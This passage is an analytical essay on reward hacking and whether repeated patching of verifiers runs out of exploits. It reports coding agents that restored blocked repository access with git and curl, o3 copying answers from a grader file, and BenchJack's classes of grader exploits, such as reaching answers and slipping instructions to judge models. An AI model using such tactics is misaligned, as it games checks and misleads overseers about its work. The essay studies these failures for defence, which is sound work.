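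Most players brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko won the tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, mostly slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of them in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own 20, which left about 81 ships against 15.

Several of Eurisko's advantages came from oddities in the rules. When a ship suffered a crew hit, its crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that no ordinary enemy could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the line alone while the others withdrew for repairs.

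The tournament's directors then changed the rules. They prohibited repairs, which made the tiny ship almost useless. Each fleet had to keep some ships back to carry fuel, and Eurisko had used warships that could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The directors closed this loophole by making the swap take longer from 1982. According to Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics II* (1983), the changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one of the new loopholes, a damaged ship sank itself so that it would not slow down the rest of the fleet.

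Eurisko designed a new fleet for 1982 and won again. This time most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. The winning strategy was therefore the next best one available, but it was quite different from the old one. Eurisko did carry over a general lesson from the first year, that the best design was usually close to an extreme without quite reaching it.

Lenat's account also makes it harder to call the people who wrote the rules careless. They had built a detailed mathematical model of the game and wrongly concluded from computer runs that the best fleet was about 20 very large ships. With about 50 adjustable features per ship and up to 100 different ships in a fleet, no systematic search could have covered the possibilities. In 1982 they had less excuse, since they knew that a program would be searching the new rules and could have asked Lenat to try a draft on Eurisko before publishing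 it.

Eurisko had Lenat's help. He reviewed its work after about every 12 hours of running time, removed bad rules of thumb, and credited the first victory about 60 percent to himself and 40 percent to Eurisko. Eurisko's goal was to win, and it did so legally. These were exploits only to the people who wrote the rules, who wanted something closer to a realistic battle.

### Correcting an objective as problems appear

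A new exploit after each patch may not matter much if designers can correct each one before it does serious harm. Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, took roughly this position in a 2019 argument with Stuart Russell, preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. LeCun held that a designer would have to be "rather incompetent" to build a powerful machine without a way to add new terms to its objective when it behaved badly. Societies already do this with laws, amending them as people find loopholes. LeCun also cited Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier.

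Russell replied that the example "makes my point for me". Facebook had changed its objective because the objective was wrong, and by then the old one had shaped what billions of people saw. LeCun had said that only very foolish people would give a powerful machine a bad objective without safeguards, and Russell pointed out that a company full of capable people had done something close to that. He was glad that Facebook could correct the mistake, but assumed that the new system was still maximising some fixed objective, which could also be wrong.

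The two agreed on more than their tone suggested. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict every consequence of a set of incentives, and concluded that designers must be able to change an objective and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. They disagreed mainly about whether a system might become so powerful that a bad objective did irreparable harm before anyone could change it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, worried about this more than LeCun did. He argued that smarter agents exploit gaps in their objectives more easily and that each gap then does more damage, which leaves less time to react.

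LeCun's approach of correcting mistakes as they appear is reasonable for most reward exploits so far. If a benchmark needs two patches and each exploit spoils 50 hours of work before somebody notices it, the total loss is 100 hours, and a thorough search in advance might have taken longer. The same approach would be negligent if the first exploit could kill someone. The designer must be able to notice mistakes in time, and the first one must do only tolerable harm.

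### Agents that got around a block

Coding agents provide a recent example of getting around a patch. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a model to fix real bugs in open-source projects. Each task used an old copy of a project, but the copy could still contain later versions with the bug fixed. An agent could find the fix with a single command that lists the project's whole history. This leak was already known, and the team applied the standard protection, which removes the later versions and the link to the online copy.

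Later in training, the agents found other ways to get the same answers. Some restored the link to GitHub with `git remote add`. Others downloaded a fresh copy of the project with `git clone` or `curl`. The team reports that the agents learned this by themselves as they became more capable, and that to its knowledge nobody had reported the behaviour before.

Cutting off the network would have stopped all of these, and Xiaomi later did so for its own coding agents. The Qwen Team kept access on because its agents needed the network to install software and read documentation. Instead, it blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word like `git`, `curl` or `wget`, and told the agent why. After reading a number of runs, the team concluded that the rule had "effectively eliminated" the cheating.

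The agents got around the first patch but apparently not the second, broader one. The report doesn't give the number of runs the team read or exploits it found, so the second result is less certain than the first. The rule also works by matching words. An agent could install a newer release of the software through Python's package manager, as Xiaomi's agent did with pytest, without mentioning a repository, and the rule as described would not block it.

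In Yudkowsky's terms, the Qwen Team's rule is a list of forbidden strategies. Yudkowsky recommended the reverse, an agent that may use only strategies its designers have approved. Cutting off the network comes closer to this because it doesn't rely on a list of bans. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's article that systems built to maximise something except for a few ad hoc bans looked "totally doomed", and he thought it unlikely that anyone would build them. He had in mind systems much more powerful than a 2026 coding agent. Still, developers do build agents with ad hoc bans, and here the approach seems to have worked well enough.

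Rogero gives other cases in which agents escalated after losing an easier route. In one, from July 2026, OpenAI's models went on to attack outside companies' systems. These cases show that agents can escalate this way, but they can't tell us how often it happens, because they are only the ones somebody noticed and thought worth reporting.

### Agents that went back to the task

Researchers have to run the same tasks with and without a block to find out how often agents replace a blocked exploit. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) did this with 13 language models on tasks such as processing data, searching logs and speeding up programs. One task was to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. OpenAI's o3 looked through the nearby folders, found a file that the grader used, and copied the answers from it in two steps. With the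 folder containing that file removed, o3 did the task honestly.

Thaman tested four protections separately and together.

| Protection | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Checks that the agent really performed each step | 4.4% |
| No access to files the task does not need | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's reach, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
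| All four | 0.8% |

The protections did not make the tasks noticeably harder to complete. The models completed 83.2 percent of them without any protections and 82.8 percent with all four, a difference that could easily be chance.

These figures allow a rough test of the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument. If agents always replaced a blocked exploit with another, each protection alone would hardly lower the rate, and the fall from all four together would be much larger than the sum of the separate falls. The separate falls add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the combined fall was 5.7. The protections must overlap somewhat, which could hide a little substitution, but many agents that lost an exploit evidently did not find a replacement. In terms of the worked example, honest work was probably the next best strategy in most of these tasks.

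Thaman also made the tasks harder without changing the available exploits. Successful honest solutions then took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and every model used exploits more often. The rate for o3 rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from zero to 1.2 percent, though a rise that small could be chance for any one model. This resembles the row of the worked example in which honest work falls to 60 and exploit C becomes worth using. A patch that seems sufficient on easy tasks may therefore fail on harder ones.

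The figure of 0.8 percent is probably too low. Thaman used fixed rules to detect known kinds of cheating, so an agent that switched to a new kind might have gone unnoticed. A manual check of 50 runs that the rules had not flagged found no missed exploits, but that is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 6 percent. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and Thaman expects such protections to become less effective as models improve.

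Training is probably the most important difference between Thaman's results and the Qwen Team's experience. Thaman's models weren't trained further on the protected tasks, so an agent that didn't see another exploit within 15 minutes had no chance to learn one. The Qwen agents made many attempts, and training reinforced whatever had earned a reward. Thaman's results are therefore somewhat reassuring for designers who patch benchmarks, but anyone patching a training environment should expect agents to search much more persistently for another exploit.

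### What a second exploit implies about fault

If an agent finds a similar exploit soon after a patch, the patch probably left the underlying cause in place. The Qwen Team's first protection removed the stored answers but left the agents able to download them again, so they still had access to a published solution. A less similar exploit does not support the same conclusion. For example, Eurisko's fast, unarmoured fleet of 1982 does not show that the directors had failed to deal with the unhittable ship of 1981.

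The second exploit does not show in either case that the first flaw was foreseeable. A designer writes a patch only after somebody has found the flaw, so the patch can be too narrow whether the flaw was obvious or obscure.

One could object that neighbouring exploits are evidence of a verifier full of holes, and that a search should have found at least one of them. This is sometimes right. If a verifier has five exploits and a short test run has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing each, it will expose at least one with probability

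1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41

instead of 0.10 for a single exploit. But if the chance is only 0.1 percent for each, five exploits raise it to just 0.5 percent. The number of exploits counts against the designer only if each was reasonably easy to find, and their mere existence doesn't establish that.

The second exploit is better evidence about what the designer did after the first. By then the designer knew what kind of flaw to look for and had an agent that could exploit it. As with the checklist in the earlier example, that makes the search much easier. A reasonable designer would attack the patched version, let training continue for a while, and read some of the runs before relying on the result. The Qwen Team did look at what its agents were doing, and that led it to write the broader rule. A developer who removed the stored history and then trained for weeks without reading any runs would be much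 more to blame for the downloads than for the original leak.

A narrow patch can still be the right thing to release first. The maker of the robot vacuum cleaner that hid dust in a heating vent should send out its two-line fix at once, even though the robot still earns its reward for low readings on the dust sensor. That gives the maker time to change the reward. It could reward the robot for dust that ends up in its bin, but would then have to stop the robot from emptying the bin and collecting the same dust again. If the maker does nothing more, and a robot starts another fire three months later by pushing dust into an open fireplace, the owner of that house has a stronger case than the owner of the burnt sofa, because the maker already knew that its robots hid dust.

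## Do rounds of patching run out of exploits?

A designer who patches one exploit and then finds another needs to know whether the exploits will run out. If the verifier has a fixed number of flaws, enough patching will remove them all, and critics can fairly blame a designer who gives up halfway. But if the patches keep creating new flaws, more patching may never make the verifier safe.

### A simple model

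Suppose a verifier starts with 20 exploits, and each patch closes one exploit and opens *r* new ones on average. The designer has to patch the original 20, then the 20*r* that those patches opened, then the 20*r*² that came with the next batch, and so on. If *r* is below 1, the expected total is

20 + 20*r* + 20*r*² + … = 20 ÷ (1 − *r*)

| *r* | Expected number of patches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 40 |
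| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 200 |
| 1 or more | No finite number |

If every patch opens exactly one new exploit, the designer always has 20 left. If the number varies around an average of 1, the count will eventually reach zero by chance, but the expected number of patches is infinite. If the average is above 1, the designer will probably never finish. For example, if the number of new exploits per patch follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of rare, independent events) with an average of 1.2, the chance of ever reaching zero is about 1 in 1,900.

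A designer can learn little about *r* from the early rounds. After ten patches, a designer whose *r* is 0.5 has 15 exploits left on average, and one whose *r* is 0.9 has 19, so the next attack will succeed against both.

A patch opens an exploit only if the same trick would have failed before the patch. Many exploits that appear after a patch were there all along, but the agent had no reason to use them while something else earned more reward. Those belong to the original 20, although whoever is patching can't easily tell them from new ones.

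### Faults in ordinary software

Software engineers have asked the same question about ordinary bugs since the 1970s. In a model that Jelinski and Moranda published in 1972, a program starts with a fixed number of faults, every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and each repair removes one fault without adding any, so *r* is zero. The failure rate then falls by the same amount with every repair.

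Even this favourable case takes a long time. Suppose there are 20 faults, and each causes a failure on average once in 100 days of testing. Testers find the first after about 5 days, but once they have fixed 19, the last takes about another 100 days to find. The first ten take about 67 days and the last ten about 293. With one fault left, there is a 74 percent chance that a month of testing produces no failure, so a month without failures is weak evidence that the program has no faults left.

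Later models dropped the assumption that all faults are equally easy to find. In one that Musa and Okumoto published in 1984, the number of failures found grows with the logarithm of testing time. Each doubling of the time brings roughly the same number of new failures, without limit. The failure rate falls in this model as well as in the earlier one, so a falling rate does not by itself show that the number of faults is finite.

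Ordinary testing also differs from reward exploits because ordinary users are not trying to make the program fail. Computer security is a closer comparison. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor has a fix for it. Stone (2022), of Google's Project Zero, a team that studies such flaws, counted 18 zero-days that came to light in attacks between January and 15 June 2022. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. In a separate post, Stone (2022) put the share at 25 percent for 2020. The Record's *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* counts 41 zero-days for all of 2022. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, attributes this to attackers taking the path of least resistance.

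In the model above, *r* equals the share of all exploits that descend from an earlier patch. With *r* at 0.5, 20 of the 40 exploits are descendants. If variants count as descendants, Project Zero's figures suggest an *r* between about 0.25 and 0.5, which is far enough below 1 for the patching to end. The comparison is rough because the counts are small, include only detected attacks, and mix flaws that a patch left open with flaws that it created.

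Yet zero-days have not run out, because companies keep writing new software. When *r* is below 1, patching eventually eliminates exploitable flaws only if nothing else is adding them. If new code adds five a month and *r* is 0.5, defenders will have to patch ten a month for as long as the code keeps coming. The same applies to a benchmark that keeps gaining tasks, or a training environment whose agent keeps learning new ways to exploit it.

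Patches can also be reversed or fail to reach the affected devices. Stone describes a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that the developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Beer found that fixes for flaws in a common graphics chip existed but had not reached the affected Android phones, including Google's own.

### Ten benchmarks, attacked twice

The most direct evidence for AI benchmarks comes from *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026), which presents BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent to audit a benchmark. The agent first maps how the benchmark's grading works and where the grader relies on something a model can influence. It then looks for known kinds of flaws, builds an exploit and tests it. The exploit must run through the benchmark's official entry point and use only the information and actions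 available to a model in a normal run.

BenchJack built working exploits for all ten benchmarks it audited. On nine of them, the exploit earned a nearly perfect score without solving a single task. Altogether it reported 219 flaws, which fall into eight classes:

- the agent and the grader share an environment
- the agent can reach the answers
- the grader runs code or data that the agent controls
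- the agent can slip instructions to a language model that acts as judge
- the grader matches text too loosely
- the scoring logic has gaps
- the grader trusts output that the agent can alter
- the agent has more permissions than the task needs

Most of the 219 flaws affect either one task or every task in a benchmark, so the number of flaws is a poor measure of how exploitable a benchmark is. One flaw in the shared grading code can be enough to get a full score, while dozens of single-task flaws may barely change the score.

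A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. When Wang and colleagues reran the original exploits, success rates dropped to near zero on almost every benchmark. When they let BenchJack attack the patched versions afresh, the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

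The team put those four benchmarks through three rounds of patching and fresh attacks. The share of hackable tasks fell in every round, from near 100 percent to below 10 percent on all four, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

Wang and colleagues think the difference comes from the original design. The four that improved had good separation between agent and grader, fixed scoring rules, and a strict format for the results the grader reads. In the others, the agent could often interfere with the grader, for instance because both ran in the same process. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". A patch could block one way of interfering, but the agent had many others.

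Their own labels fit this explanation only loosely. They list a shared environment as a main flaw of four benchmarks, but one of these, SWE-bench Pro, still improved. Of the six without that label, only three improved. The three-round result also covers only benchmarks that had already responded well to one round, so it can't show what three rounds would have done for the six that hadn't. Zero means that BenchJack, running on the coding agent Claude Code, found no more exploits, though a stronger attacker might have found some.

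### A loop of attacks and repairs

Two further studies repeated the cycle many more times. In June 2026, Zhong and colleagues introduced the hacker-fixer loop, in which language models play three roles. The hacker, which can read the verifier's code, has up to three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer edits the verifier to block the exploit. The solver then tries the task honestly, and the loop keeps the patch only if the solver still passes. The hacker attacks the new version next. The loop stops when three attempts in a row fail or it reaches its round limit. Fixers working on different tasks share their general-purpose patches.

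One task shows why a single round of patching is often not enough. The agent has to set up a virtual display that supports three screen sizes. Models found three independent ways to pass without doing this. They installed empty packages with the right names, ran a dummy process that looked like the display, or replaced the command that reports the screen sizes with one that prints the expected answer. Patching any one of these leaves the other two. A designer who discovered them one after another would be removing exploits that had all been available from the start.

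On KernelBench, the benchmark of GPU programs whose clock could be falsified, the patching loop seemed to run out of exploits. Zhong and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out 15 published exploits in 133 attacks. Before hardening, 62 percent succeeded, but from the eighth round onwards none did. The success rate of attacks without a hint fell from 76 percent to zero for Gemini and from 61 percent to zero for Claude Opus 4.7.

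However, the team collected these attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. They argue that this is fair because an attacker who sees neither the verifier nor its verdict would submit the same program to every version. That is true of such an attacker, but the test is more like rerunning an old exploit than launching a new attack with knowledge of the new code. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

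Before the team relaxed two overly strict defences, the loop's final verifier rejected every honest solution as well as every attack. The loop did not detect that the fixers had blocked the standard tool for compiling custom kernels, because Zhong and colleagues had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver, and that program never calls the tool. In round 11 a fixer noticed and corrected the problem, and 94 percent of Gemini's honest solutions passed, but within two rounds fixers had copied the faulty defence back from the shared collection. When the team relaxed the same two defences in the version from round 5, the success rate of Gemini's unaided attacks rose from zero to 61 percent, so at that stage the loop had stopped those attacks mainly by making the verifier reject almost everything.

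The gains on Terminal Bench, the benchmark of command-line jobs, were smaller. Over 77 tasks, the success rate of known exploits fell from 50 to 39 percent and that of unaided attacks from 39 to 17 percent, but the share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76 to 65 percent. Some tasks could not be patched by changing the verifier. One requires the agent to overwrite a file several times so that nobody can recover it, but inside the test container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

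In one version of the loop, where the hacker could not read the verifier's code, the patches raised the success rate of known exploits from 42.9 to 50.7 percent, even though unaided attacks fell by half. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the fixers had added scripts that the known exploits could take over, and that the hacker had never tried attacks of that kind. This is good evidence that *r* can be above zero in practice.

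### Separating the grader first

In October 2026, Zeng and colleagues changed the order of work by first moving the verifier into a separate container and copying over only the files it is supposed to grade. Patching comes afterward, and each patch has to pass a review, a replay of earlier honest solutions, and a new honest attempt. A weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna on Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Terra on KernelBench) carries out the attacks and repairs, and stronger models then test the result. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

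| State of the verifier | No help | Known exploits described | Verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated, no patches | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After 10 rounds | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Honest work hardly suffered, with 91.2 percent of Opus 5's honest attempts passing at the end compared with 93.1 percent at the start.

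Separating the agent from the verifier provided most of the protection against known exploits. When Zeng and colleagues ran all 15 rounds without separation, Opus 5 still succeeded in 82.0 percent of attempts with the exploits described and 92.8 percent with the code visible. This result supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own data does, because it compares the same tasks with and without separation. The June loop kept the agent and verifier in one container, which probably explains why ten rounds barely reduced the same eight known exploits.

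Against an attacker who can read the code, patching made fast progress at first and then slowed. The first two rounds took 19 points off Opus 5's success rate, and the next 13 took off another 14. At the pace of the last five rounds, reaching zero would take about 80 more, and the pace was still falling. This doesn't show that exploits are endless, because the loop stops working on a task when Luna fails three times in a row. Progress may have slowed because Luna stopped finding exploits that Opus 5 could still find.

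After the verifiers for 53 KernelBench tasks were hardened, Opus 5 never exploited them without seeing their code, even when given descriptions of known exploits. When it could see the code, it succeeded in 81.1 percent of attempts. A designer could reasonably stop patching at that point if they expect agents to see only the task, but not if they publish the verifier, as most benchmark maintainers do.

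Some of the later exploits depended on earlier patches. In a Terminal Bench task about a bug in an astronomy library, the verifier used a borrowed routine to compare results. The agent's code could alter that routine, and the hacker disabled it. The fixer wrote a replacement, which the next attack overwrote. The fixer then wrote the comparisons directly into the tests.

In a KernelBench task on averaging a large array, Terra found no more exploits after five successful patches, and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then exploited it by running the calculation on the CPU, while the new, tamper-resistant timer measured only the GPU. A timer that measured all the elapsed time would have counted that work, so the new timer seems to have made this exploit possible.

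Zeng and colleagues also collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated version and repaired them all at once. With the usual checks on honest work, Opus 5 could still beat the repaired version in 83.3 percent of attempts with the code visible, 20 percentage points more than after the full loop. The loop also used more computing, so not all of that gap comes from attacking each new version. But the gap is what one would expect if some exploits only appear, or only become worth trying, after a patch.

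### Two counts of the same audit

Both papers begin with an audit of five collections of command-line tasks. Zhong and colleagues report that 323 of 1,968 tasks (16 percent) are hackable, while Zeng and colleagues report 409 of 1,860 (22 percent). Both papers draw on the same 3,632 successful attacks by the same three models.

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), who released the data, note in *Terminal Wrench* that some of the collections overlap, which explains the difference in the number of tasks. Two collections share 88 tasks and another two share 20. Counting each shared task once reduces the total from 1,968 to 1,860.

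The number of hackable tasks is harder to reconcile. Both papers report 238 in SETA, the large set of automatically generated tasks. The whole increase is in the Terminal Bench family, where the count rises from 85 to 171. In Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, it rises from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Double counting can't explain this, because Bercovich and colleagues list only 107 hackable tasks in that family even with overlaps included. The total of 409 is also higher than the 395 candidates from which they confirmed their 331. None of the papers explains the increase. Without an explanation, "between a sixth and a quarter" is as precise as the evidence allows. All of these are minimum figures, because the attackers could not read the verifiers.

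Human reviewers have been patching Terminal Bench too. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 revised 28 of the 89 tasks after a community review. If the later count of 47 hackable tasks is right, at least 19 of them went through that review unchanged.

### When the patches leave the score alone

The strongest claim that patching does not converge comes from *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026), which introduces SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated systems of social rules. The researchers made 32 of them by taking real regulations and removing the amendments that had later closed loopholes. A language model in training proposes strategies in ordinary prose, and a second model works out their consequences and awards points. When a strategy exploits a loophole, the system adds a written rule against it to the prompt, and later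 proposals that break the rule earn nothing.

Liu and colleagues extended the training from 10 rounds to 100 in five of these environments. Loopholes kept accumulating throughout, reaching 12 for the salary cap in American professional basketball, 64 for drug patents and 65 for airline tickets. The highest scores mostly came early. Later proposals were often the same basic trick, reworded to fit the new rules.

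This is partly a result of how the experiment works. Every patch is a sentence in the prompt, while the simulator and its scoring never change. In the airline environment, the traveller earns a point for every dollar saved, so evading the airline's conditions remains just as rewarding after the system adds rules. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation persists "unless a patch repairs the reward function itself". SocioHack therefore shows what happens when a designer adds prohibitions and leaves the incentive in place, but it can't show whether repairing the score would have ended the exploitation.

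Exploits may have been running out even under the prohibitions. By the last round, the pass rate was zero in four of the five environments, which suggests the model could no longer write a proposal that satisfied all the accumulated rules. The count of loopholes also depends on a language model's judgement of which strategies are distinct. Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a mechanism, not a measurement of real-world damage.

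But legislators often have no other kind of patch, and the record for drug patents is not encouraging. American law lets the maker of a branded drug delay a generic competitor by suing over patents. In 2003 Congress limited these delays to one 30-month stay per generic application. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that payments to delay generics could violate antitrust law. Bills against further tactics were still pending in 2026. The model in SocioHack used the same tactics in roughly the same order, without being told to look for loopholes.

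### What a theorem says about perfect rewards

A mathematical result in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) may seem to show that patching never ends. The paper compares a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, the reward the designer actually uses. It calls the pair hackable if the proxy ranks one policy (a way of behaving) above another and the true reward ranks them in the opposite order. If the pair is unhackable, raising the agent's proxy score can never lower its true reward.

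Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, this proxy is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen, but the owner prefers the latter.

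The picture changes if the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies under the proxy that ignores the kitchen:

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and the attic nine times in ten | 0.9 | 1.9 |

The proxy now prefers the policy that the owner likes less. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is always possible when every random policy is available, with two exceptions. Either the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless. In this strict sense, patches make a proxy safe only if they make its ranking exactly right.

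But the theorem proves only that a bad pair of policies exists. It does not show that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or how much harm would follow. A robot that maximizes the proxy still cleans two of the three rooms. Skalse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pan and others built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five, although practically any such proxy would be hackable under the theorem. Skalse and colleagues also show that if the agent can choose from only a finite set of policies, some useful unhackable proxies always exist, and they describe their own definition as conservative.

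The answer is more hopeful under a less strict definition of hackability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, under which a proxy is hackable if the best policy for the proxy does worse on the true reward than a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training. The paper proves, under its assumptions, that its repair method yields a reward that is not hackable in this sense. Neither result implies anything about *r*. A designer could close every exploit that matters in practice and still have a proxy that is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

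### Telling a stock from a source

Designers most often report whether the old exploit still works, which is the least informative measurement. Wang and colleagues found that the old exploit's success rate dropped to near zero almost everywhere, including on benchmarks that a new attack could still break completely. An attacker's failure to find more exploits is not much more informative. When Zhong and colleagues ran their loop on KernelBench with no shared patches and a hacker that could not see the code, the loop rated the verifier robust at the second round, while 52 percent of known exploits still worked.

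A designer can measure *r* directly by running each exploit found after a patch against the original version. An exploit that works there was part of the original stock, and one that fails was probably opened by a patch. For example, if a designer has made 30 patches and 6 of the exploits found along the way fail against the original, *r* is about 0.2, and an original stock of 20 would need 25 patches in total. If 27 fail, *r* is about 0.9, and the same stock would need 200. The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out exploits that nobody has found yet. A hacker-fixer loop already keeps the attacks and the old versions of the verifier, so the check would take little extra work.

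The effort needed to find each new exploit also helps show whether exploits are running out, provided that the attacker stays the same. If the number of exploits is finite and the patches are sound, that effort should grow from round to round, as it does for the last few faults in a program. If the twentieth exploit takes no more attempts than the second, something is adding new exploits. Changing the attacker spoils the comparison, because when a new model breaks a verifier that an older one could not, the flaw may have been there from the start.

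Designers can estimate how many exploits remain by comparing what two independent attackers find, a method biologists use to count fish. If one attacker finds 12 exploits, another finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. If only one is the same, the estimate is 120, and most of the exploits have yet to be found. Models with similar training tend to find the same exploits, which makes the estimate too low, so the attackers should be as different as possible.

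All of these figures should be reported with the share of honest solutions that pass. The KernelBench verifier that rejected every attack and every honest kernel would have scored perfectly on any measure that counted only exploits.

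## When do repeated patches point to a structural problem?

If an agent finds a new exploit after every patch, one person's slip is unlikely to explain them all. People then often call the problem structural, meaning that it comes from the method, the architecture or the organisation. Somebody chose each of these, so calling the problem structural changes who might be at fault but doesn't settle whether anyone is at fault.

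### Three meanings of "structural"

A problem can be structural because the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Rogero lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. The same gap between proxy and aim appears outside reinforcement learning. In a study that Rogero cites, Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models learned to recognise scans from hospitals with more pneumonia, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. An engineer can narrow such a gap but rarely close it. Any fault then lies with whoever chose the measure and decided how hard to train on it and what the agent could do in the meantime.

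A problem can also be structural because the agent can reach its grader. BenchJack's audit found that patches helped much less on benchmarks with this weakness. Someone who writes a single task usually cannot correct it, because the task runs inside a framework that somebody else built, but the team that maintains the framework can.

The source may also be an organisation that rewards speed over checking. Suppose a company sets its staff a target for new training tasks and gives reviewers five minutes for each. Many kinds of flaws will get through, and better programmers would reduce them only a little. Managers could reduce them more by lowering the target or giving reviewers more time.

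The patches themselves give some indication of which problem a designer has.

| Source of the exploits | What the patches have in common | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| The reward is a proxy | Each blocks another way to score without achieving the aim | Whoever chose the measure and how hard to train on it |
| The agent can reach its grader | Each protects another file, function or process from the agent | The team that maintains the framework |
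| The organisation favours speed | Very little, except that nobody looked before release | The managers who set targets and time for checking |

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards to contracts to explain why the gap in a proxy is hard to close. A complete contract would state what each party must do and receive in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long held that people can't normally write one. In the paper's example, a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement doesn't cover a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or peas that arrive rotten, even though it looks complete.

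Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", though they accept that some are plain drafting errors. They list several reasons for the gaps, and these have different implications for fault:

- The designer could not think of the circumstance. Nobody is at fault for that gap.
- The designer decided that looking further would take too much effort. Whether this was reasonable depends on the likely harm, as in the Hand formula.
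- Nobody knows how to express the aim in a form the agent can learn. Any fault lies in the decision to train the agent anyway.
- The designer planned to revise the reward after seeing what happened. The fault would be in not watching, or not revising.

The predictability of gaps also counts against designers. People who know a contract will have gaps rely on things like custom, courts or renegotiation to fill them. A farmer knows that a buyer won't want rotten peas, even if the contract doesn't mention them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that AI agents lack this background, and they propose research on how to supply it. So a designer who isn't at fault for a gap can still be at fault for having no way to notice it.

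The comparison is weaker for revision, because a trained agent keeps what the old reward taught it, whereas the old terms of a contract no longer matter much once the parties agree on new ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives an example from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In February 2026, staff noticed that the model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The company changed the environments where the model had learned this habit. It also discarded three days of training and resumed from a version without the habit, which changing the environments alone would have left in place, at least at first.

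### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine from the Canadian company AECL. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traces how the company dealt with one suspected cause after another.

AECL modified its machines in September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. It told users that its analysis showed a safety improvement of "at least five orders of magnitude". In December a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, injured another patient. The hospital's physicist later wrote that, because of the new safety devices, staff had not suspected an overdose.

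In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The patient received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose and later died. According to the hospital's physicist, AECL staff said they knew of no other overdoses. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and four days later the same thing happened to another man, who also died.

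AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals disable the key operators used for corrections. In January 1987, a different software flaw caused another overdose in Yakima. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped a safety check. The repair was a very short change that set the counter to a fixed number instead of incrementing it.

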